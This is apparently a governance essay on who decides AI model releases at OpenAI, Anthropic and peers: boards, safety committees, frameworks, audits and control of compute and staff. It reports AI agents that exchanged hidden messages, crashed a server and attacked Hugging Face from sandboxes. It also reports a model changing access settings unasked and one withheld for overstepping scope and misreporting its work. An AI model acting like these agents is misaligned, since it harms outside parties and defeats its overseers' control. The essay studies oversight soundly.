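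This sworn evidence, from the person best placed to know, shows that the SSC has delayed releases. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict, because OpenAI has not made public which models were involved, why the committee wanted more time or how long the delays lasted. If the company agreed readily each time, the SSC may never have had to use its power to halt a release against resistance. But two requests may understate its influence, because executives may hold back models that they expect it to reject.

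According to Sharma, Anthropic's documents give its board a narrower role. Under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide. The board has to approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already create. Both the board and the LTBT must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, the company's written assessment.

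Singling out this argument makes sense because a developer could use it to justify almost any release so long as a competitor had something similar on sale, and its executives would have an interest in believing it. But Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds, and how the board, the trust and management would resolve a disagreement. The executives will also probably be the first to judge whether a case relies "heavily" on the argument, and if they decide that it doesn't, the report need not go to the board for approval.

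Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Sharma says the committee helps oversee model safety and security, and mentions no power to halt a release.

Anthropic has not published a rule like OpenAI's mission-only rule either. Its directors balance interests on safety questions as they do on any others. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

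The evaluator's dispute does not concern the risks that other developers create, so Anthropic's special rule would not bring it to the board. The directors could still step in, because Delaware law lets them direct the company's business, but they would have to learn of the dispute and decide to take it over from the executives.

The table applies both companies' arrangements to the evaluator's case.

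| Body | Power over the launch | Power over the people in charge | How it would probably hear of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Can halt the release | None of its own | From the material it reviews before a release |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Acts through the SSC | Appoints and removes the company's directors | From the SSC, or from members who sit on both boards |
| OpenAI's company board | Can postpone the release | Appoints and removes the chief executive | From executives |
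| Anthropic's board | Can postpone the release, and must approve certain Risk Reports | Appoints and removes the chief executive | From executives, perhaps through the safety and risk committee |
| LTBT | Must approve the same Risk Reports | Elects and removes four of seven directors | From the company's leaders or the directors it elects |
| Anthropic's founders, through Class F | None through this share | Cast 50.1% of the votes for the other three directors | From the chief executive and president, who are members |

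### The case for board authority

The chief executive has customers waiting and revenue targets to meet. The evaluator knows her test well but may know little about the consequences of a delay or the model's potential benefits. A board can hear from both. Its outside directors did not build the model and do not run the launch, so they have less reason than the executive or the evaluator to defend past work. This applies Fama and Jensen's argument for separate ratification to the top of the company.

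A board can also pay for a delay. Sharma argues that companies should fund a pause before they need one, and suggests that directors ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. The directors would learn which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to its cash and its executives' pay. The Tech Portal reports, for example, that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. An evaluator with a veto could stop a release but couldn't renegotiate those contracts or raise money to cover any shortfall.

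Only someone above the chief executive can penalize him for ignoring a safeguard. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause must sign the decision and record the reasons before the release. If management bypasses a safeguard, the matter should go promptly to the responsible board committee, with clear consequences for those involved. Executives are unlikely to impose such penalties on themselves, and evaluators cannot impose them because they work for the executives.

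Directors also answer to outsiders. They are publicly known and have legal duties, and shareholders or an attorney general may sue them for neglecting those duties. Employees who decided whether to release a dangerous model would have no comparable responsibility to the public.

All of this depends on directors being independent in practice. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Stock-exchange rules would normally keep an executive off that committee, but they exempt companies like Anthropic in which one holder controls the board. Both facts weaken the claim that the board reviews launches independently, though neither proves that anyone has acted badly.

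### The problem of learning late

Critics of board authority object that directors learn about a fault after the staff do, and usually from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check. Blue Bell's managers had the results of the failed tests, but its directors, according to the shareholders, heard nothing and so could not ask about them.

OpenAI's arrangements deal with part of this problem. Kolter, who heads the SSC, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the directors regularly receive, and anything else they are sent about AI safety and security. The company therefore can't tell its board something and keep it from him. But if executives don't tell the board about a fault, he won't learn of it from the board's papers.

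The events of summer 2026 show how much can happen before a problem reaches the top. OpenAI was testing models as agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a program isolated. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such exchanges that month but did not grasp their significance.
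- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- Agents then spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

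Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. Even if executives had passed on everything they understood, the directors might have learned little in May, because the staff had not yet worked out what they were seeing.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the SSC has enough support. All the committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group, and such staff may exist without public evidence of them. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what support the committee gets. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did little to ease the concern when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the operating company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit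 a "grantmaking organization".

Christiano has the technical background to ask the right questions about a test, but a part-time expert would still need people to read the results for him.

Defenders of board authority can reply that OpenAI has already agreed to provide that help. The California memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and access to technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this provision to obtain its own analysts, who would read raw test results and speak to evaluators without an executive in the room. They would still be few compared with the company's technical staff, so they would have to choose what to examine.

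A committee with the power to approve releases can make executives bring it evidence, so it need not discover evaluators' results for itself. It can refuse to consider a launch until it receives the results of every failed test, each with a written explanation from the people who ran it. Aghion and Tirole give much the same advice to a principal who fears a disaster, provided that she can verify the evidence. Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC already works partly in this way, since its requests for data delayed models even when it did not formally request a delay.

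An outside check may help with verification. In September 2026, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on how they control their models. CNA (2026) reported the agreed deadlines after a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place, and each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

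Under these terms, the committee reviews compliance, which gives it information but no power over a release. How much it learns will depend largely on whether the auditor reports to the committee or to management. If executives choose, pay and brief the auditor, the directors could remain about as dependent on those executives as before.

Public reporting would let outsiders judge whether the directors use what they learn. The attorneys general require OpenAI's company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The first was nearly due in September 2026, but the company had not yet published it. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover when the SSC delayed releases and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the LTBT, which at least gives the trustees a regular chance to speak publicly.

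Directors could also hear from staff directly. The Boeing shareholders complained that employees' safety concerns had no route to the board, and a company can easily create one. The evaluator could then send her result to a board committee without the chief executive's permission. The directors would receive some false alarms and need technical help to identify them, but they would no longer rely on executives to tell them that a dispute exists.

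These replies work best for decisions made at a set time, such as a release, which can wait for a committee to meet and read the evidence. Training, testing and internal use go on every day, and the damage may be done before a part-time committee can meet. The SSC could have refused to release the models that attacked Hugging Face, but those models were still in testing. Its power over releases would have made no difference unless someone on the staff had recognised the danger and called the committee that weekend.

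## Executives and their safety advisers

Executives make most same-day decisions, such as whether to continue a training run, because a part-time board committee can't make them. They rely on advisers who have read the test results more closely than they have. Developers describe the procedure in their safety frameworks. At OpenAI, safety advisers take part in every major release decision but can't block a release.

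### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

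The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence. A decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on any release that might plausibly cross a threshold, unless existing safeguards already deal with the risk. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to find the most an attacker could get from it. The rule also covers some agents that only OpenAI's own staff will use.
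2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the SAG.
3. The SAG concludes that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or asks for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or attacks by human experts.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
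5. The SAG recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or different terms of release.
6. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf.
7. The SSC can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

In the weeks after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the directors could hold back a model even if the company's leadership considered it safe.

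The SAG has little formal power. Leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so strictly the SAG has no right even to be consulted. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. A chair who kept recommending delays might soon be replaced. The SAG also recommends amendments to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them.

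The SAG's real authority may be much greater, because a chief executive who can't judge a cybersecurity test will usually take its advice. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens at OpenAI. The company promises to record the SAG's reasoning internally and to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it doesn't promise to disclose when leadership rejects a recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so some could notice a disagreement that the public wouldn't hear about.

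Suppose the evaluator in the launch case worked under this procedure. Her model changed access settings that nobody had asked it to touch, and none of the three tracked capabilities covers that directly. If the model had already reached High in a capability such as cybersecurity, OpenAI would require a safeguards report on misalignment, the risk that the model does harm of its own accord, and her result would belong in that report. Otherwise, she could try to have it included in the Capabilities Report as an observation that affects how to read the scores. The SAG might then recommend the three-week retest, but the chief executive could still launch on time.

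The framework also doesn't specify which team must do the testing, so a reorganisation can change who assesses the models without any amendment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The revision OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the decision to Astra, a new model close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely written in 2023. It promised closer monitoring, safeguards earlier in development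 and more computing power for studying how its systems reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, while it prepared the new version. None of the changes reported then concerned who makes the final decision.

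The new version had apparently not come out by 1 December 2026. In mid-November Stokel-Walker still described the 2025 procedure, in which the SAG recommends and Altman or his delegate decides.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that a developer should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its long-term aim is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was also working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Those responsible may take the result to the SAG, and the SSC oversees the process. If OpenAI follows this consistently,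 evaluators' findings will reach a decision-maker several times during development instead of once before release. But referral to the SAG is optional, and neither document replaces the rule that leadership decides.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical, the level for the most dangerous models. It also committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing framework, and set out stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI can fairly argue that specifying those safeguards satisfied its commitment, but it had not updated the framework first. Under the framework's ordinary procedure, the leadership that wants to release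 a Critical model also makes the final decision on whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to deploy a model. The officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the two had to share any decision to deploy, and the evidence for it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. They still make most decisions under the current policy, except on the Risk Reports that need approval from the board and the LTBT.

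On paper, this gives the Responsible Scaling Officer more authority than OpenAI gives the SAG, because he takes part in the decision itself. But he has a veto only if the chief executive cannot proceed without his agreement; otherwise, he is an adviser.

Anthropic gave the post in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. A founder who understands the models is harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary risk manager. But he also has a large stake in the company and helps lead the research he might have to hold back. Anthropic's share prospectus doesn't specify who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

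Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its February 2025 framework, when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, and an "appropriate" governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company named its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of bodies that review its response to such a model. In September 2025 it extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. The reviewing committee has more power than the SAG, because general release requires its approval. But its members work for the company, and the word "appropriate" leaves management room to choose which committee reviews the case.

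| Developer | Who assesses | Who advises | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who write the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The SAG | The chief executive or his delegate | The SSC, which can halt a release, and the board |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the risk assessments | Internal reviewers and sometimes outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and LTBT approval for some Risk Reports | The board |
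| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Safety and responsibility councils | The governance body that reviews the safety case | Senior Google executives and the board of Alphabet, its parent company |

Meta and xAI differ from all three in that the chief executive also controls most of the shareholders' votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta's February 2025 framework leaves approval to a leadership team, after researchers and other reviewers have assessed the remaining risk. But whatever a framework provides, directors who blocked a release against the chief executive's wishes would know that he could vote them out, which neither Altman nor Dario Amodei can do alone.

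### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 weighted criteria that drew on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, the researchers recorded their reasoning and the supporting passages. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

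Governance had the widest gap between typical and best practice. Its criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median company scored 20%, but one that combined the best of its competitors' commitments would have reached 75%. The researchers suggest that companies could close this gap sooner than the other gaps because other industries already know how to govern risk, whereas some methods for analysing the risks of AI don't exist yet.

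They found that it was often unclear who had the last word or a veto on the final decision. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which would let them continue without breaking their word.

Scores for challenge and audit were lower still. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The researchers note that such roles help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety in other industries.

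These percentages measure what companies have written down. A developer might have a strong internal audit team and never mention it, or describe an impressive procedure and ignore it. The researchers acknowledge this. They add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. The study also predates OpenAI's May 2026 framework and Anthropic's current policy. Its finding about who has the final say still holds in part, since Stokel-Walker found the same uncertainty in Anthropic's prospectus a year later.

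### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. The framework has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

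The Code asks each signatory to assign four responsibilities:

- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who run the research or product work that creates the risk;
- support and monitoring, by at least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer;
- assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole system works, for example by a head of internal audit.

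The third of these comes closest to a rule on safety advisers. It separates the person who challenges a launch from the people building the product, which Fama and Jensen would recognise as separating control from management. But the Code doesn't give that person a veto, so a company can comply even if its chief executive launches a product over the chief risk officer's objections.

California's SB 53 is less specific and lets each company choose who decides. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the framework must describe the internal governance that ensures it is carried out. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. The maximum fine is small next to the revenue from a major model. Companies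 also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules. It makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the European Code. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The framework names no individual officer. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that leaves the decision to the chief executive or his delegate. The published *Frontier Governance Framework* is a summary of what OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may be more precise.

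The new framework covers more dangers, including loss of control. Its tiers for that risk account for a model's potential for unauthorised action, so the launch-case evaluator would have a clearer place to report her result. However, OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has also questioned whether the company follows the framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. A court would have to decide whether that broke the law.

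### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model it had launched earlier that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. Jain also said that a model that sticks closely to its instructions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

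This case is close to the launch case. An agent goes beyond what its user asked, and the company must choose between shipping it and waiting. OpenAI waited, even though its Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for staying within scope. So a developer whose chief executive has the last word can hold back a model for a reason its thresholds don't cover.

Much less is known about how OpenAI reached the decision. Jain's role suggests that the safety systems staff assessed the model, but the statement doesn't name the person who decided. Under the framework, that would be Altman or someone he designated. OpenAI has not said whether the SAG recommended against release, whether executives wanted to launch and gave way, or whether the SSC intervened. Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's delays dates from May, so it can't show which of these happened. Jain's statement also omits the test results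 and the bar itself.

What the episode shows about authority depends on these details. If Altman stopped the release on his own judgement, that would be evidence for trusting chief executives. If he accepted a SAG recommendation he disliked, it would show that advisers without a veto can still prevail. If the SSC ordered him to stop, that would be evidence for board control. The company also had reasons besides safety to be careful that week. Days earlier it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and executives from leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. A launch that went wrong would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI, so the decision is weak evidence of how its executives would act under less scrutiny.

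### The case for a chief executive who decides

GPT-6.1 Astra's trade-off between unauthorised actions and unfinished jobs is a good argument for giving one person the final decision. An evaluator who tests for unauthorised actions will find too many. A product manager will see customers abandon agents that give up halfway through a job. The company has to decide how much of one fault to accept in order to reduce the other, and neither measurement can determine that. The chief executive hears from both of them, and from people who know about security, customers and rival models, so he is well placed to combine their knowledge.

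Having one person decide also makes it clear whom to blame. If a committee of evaluators, product managers and lawyers approves a harmful model, each member can say they relied on the others. When the chief executive personally accepts the remaining risk, the board knows whose judgement failed and can dismiss them.

Under the framework's rule against filibusters, decisions do not have to wait for the SAG. Otherwise, the SAG could block a launch by never finishing its review, without anyone having to defend a refusal. The rule also helps in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could be dangerous. For urgent risks, OpenAI has a fast track in which the SAG's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

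Executives' ability to act quickly can also serve caution. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning that was preparing models for release, along with many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive can stop work across many teams with one instruction, whereas an evaluator with the power to refuse approval could have stopped only the model she was evaluating.

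Evaluators also have biases. People will blame an evaluator if she approves a model that does harm, but hardly anyone will notice if she delays a harmless one. She therefore has a personal reason to ask for one more test, even when the chance of a fault is tiny and customers would benefit from the model now. A chief executive feels the effects of delay, which is an advantage whenever the alarm is false.

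### Commercial incentives and the checks on them

Critics object that the chief executive feels the losses from waiting more strongly than the harm from launching, because much of the harm falls on other people. Invented figures for the launch case show how far this can distort a decision. Suppose that a delay would cost the company $40 million, and that launching with a real fault would cause $2 billion in damage, of which the company would lose $300 million through compensation and lost business. Suppose also that the retest would certainly reveal a real fault, and ignore what customers lose by waiting.

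If p is the probability that the fault is real, an executive who counts only the company's money will wait when 300p is greater than 40, or when p is above about 13%. If he counts everyone's losses, he should wait when 2,000p is greater than 40, or when p is above 2%. Between 2% and 13%, launching on time is good for the company and bad for the world. At 5%, launching carries an expected loss of $15 million for the company and $100 million in total, while waiting costs $40 million. A chief executive who launches in this range may be neither careless nor dishonest, but doing what shareholders usually pay him to do.

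California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar accusation in a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the lawsuit describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

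OpenAI can point to its own conduct in reply. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a statement of 30 November in which the company recalled that it had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, even though this put it at a disadvantage against competitors. The pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra show that its executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But in both cases public alarm had already given the company more to lose by going ahead. In terms of the example, the company's share of any damage had grown, and its threshold had moved closer to the public's.

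In the same statement, OpenAI asked for common rules requiring every developer to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new level of capability. It wanted these partly so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. In giving this reason, OpenAI conceded much of the critics' point, since it treated competition as a pressure that a well-meaning executive may be unable to resist alone. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too, but they would not help with a fault that they failed to anticipate.

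Outside assessors offer another check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI says they will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps too much control. OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information from it on grounds such as security or intellectual property, while Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's account of these restrictions comes largely from the assessors' own announcements.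 An assessor who can't choose whom to interview might never speak to an evaluator whose results reflect badly on the company.

Internal audit has the narrower job of checking whether executives follow their own procedure. Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work and, in a well-run company, report to a committee of the board instead of the chief executive. They could pick a few releases each quarter and check whether staff ran every test the framework required and whether reports of failed tests reached the SAG in the words of the people who ran them. If leadership rejected a recommendation, the auditors could check whether anyone recorded why and whether the promised safeguards were working on launch day.

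These questions leave the launch decision with the chief executive but make it riskier for him to hide bad news. An executive who expects an audit has less reason to omit the evaluator's result from the report, because the directors may later find out. Omitting a failed test from a safety report is surely the kind of misconduct that Aghion and Tirole say closer scrutiny reduces.

OpenAI's published frameworks allow such a function but don't create one. The Preparedness Framework mentions internal audits only in connection with security, and commits OpenAI to investigating breaches that employees report. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it carries out legal and compliance reviews, but doesn't say whether the reviewers can go to the board without executives' permission.

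OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to read the evaluator's result, hear the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommend a retest, write down his reasons for not retesting and launch on schedule, so an auditor would have nothing to object to if he did. The auditor could report the decision to the directors, but they might not learn of it until customers had begun using the model.

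## Control through compute, money and staffing

An executive who controls an evaluator's time, processors and colleagues can settle a dispute over a launch without ruling on it. If he leaves the processors with another team, she cannot run the three-week retest, and on launch day she has one ambiguous result and no confirmed fault. Nobody has rejected her concern, so there is no decision for an auditor to examine or the board to reverse.

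Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case at the company. By spring 2026 its staff were producing reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Having too few people to check the tasks was enough to let faulty ones into training, even if nobody had decided that this was acceptable.

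### How testing time limits authority

Suppose the model in the launch case has a real fault, and each day of testing has a 15% chance of revealing it. If the days are independent, the chance of finding the fault within n days is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is about 80% for ten days and 48% for four. An evaluator who holds a veto but gets only four days will therefore miss the fault just over half the time. She could still block the release, but she would have little more than a suspicion to justify it.

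A shortage of processors has the same effect. If the 15% depends on how many attempts she can run in a day, ten days with 40% of the processors get her as far as four days with all of them.

A clean result after a short test is also weaker evidence than it seems. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the fault is real, she should still put the chance at about 34% after four clean days, 16% after ten, and 3% after the full three weeks. An executive who launches after four clean days, believing the fault has been ruled out, is therefore taking about a one-in-three chance that it is real.

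Independence means that missing the fault on Monday does not change the chance of finding it on Tuesday. Real tests often break this assumption, which can help or hurt the evaluator. The table compares three cases, all with a 15% chance of finding the fault on the first day. In the second, there is a 50% chance that her tests cannot reach the fault. If they can, they have a 30% chance of finding it each day. In the third, the fault is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, and she checks 15 new ones each day.

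| Days of testing | Independent days | Tests with a blind spot | Search without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 38% | 60% |
| 7 | 68% | 46% | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% | 100% |
| 21 | 97% | 50% | 100% |

If the tests have a blind spot, going from four days to ten raises the chance of finding the fault by only 11 percentage points, and no amount of time raises it above 50%. An executive could reasonably refuse more days for the same tests and pay for different ones instead. In a search without repeats, the last few days matter a great deal, because stopping after four of the seven days leaves a 40% chance of missing the fault.

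OpenAI's staff have had less time for each model. In a July 2026 memo that WIRED obtained, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned in October, described a culture of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. When release cycles shorten, a safety team needs more people or processors to do the same amount of testing, though neither remark shows that a particular test was too short.

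### What managers control besides compute

A team needs compute to run experiments and staff to read the results, and neither substitutes well for the other. Extra processors would have done little to clear Anthropic's backlog of flags, because a person had to judge each one. Staff cuts also take longer to reverse, because a new evaluator may need months to learn how a model behaves, whereas a manager can return processors to a team in an afternoon.

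Reporting lines determine who settles a dispute. A disagreement between the heads of safety and research reaches the chief executive if both report to him, but a vice president who oversees both can settle it, and he may never hear of it. OpenAI moved towards the second arrangement in July 2026. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* relays WIRED's report that the safety teams would report to Amelia Glaese, whose job expanded to cover both research and safety. Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and his interim successor, Saachi Jain, reports to Glaese. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

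Pay and promotion are less visible means of control. A manager who sets an evaluator's bonus and chooses her next job does not need to order her to drop a test, because the evaluator can guess that another delay would hurt her prospects. Shares in the company also give her a reason to want a successful launch. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the people who told Fortune about OpenAI's compute budget insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both.

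An executive who can reorganise staff can undo any right that belongs to a team by dissolving the team. If a policy requires a preparedness team's approval, dissolving that team leaves nobody with the right to refuse, even if every member keeps their job. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, formed in 2024 to promote the company's mission, and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

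### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the compute it had been pledged. OpenAI's leaders reviewed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model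 to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

No executive or board is reported to have formally withdrawn the pledge. Leaders set quarterly budgets and decided requests one at a time, and through those routine decisions the team did not get most of the promised compute.

The pledge's wording made this easier. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The pledge also covered superintelligence alignment as a whole, and OpenAI said at the time that it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore argue that other teams' work counted towards the total. It did not respond to Kahn's questions.

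The promise could lose value even if it was kept, because the words "to date" tied it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. If its amount of compute grew at the same rate, a fixed 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years.

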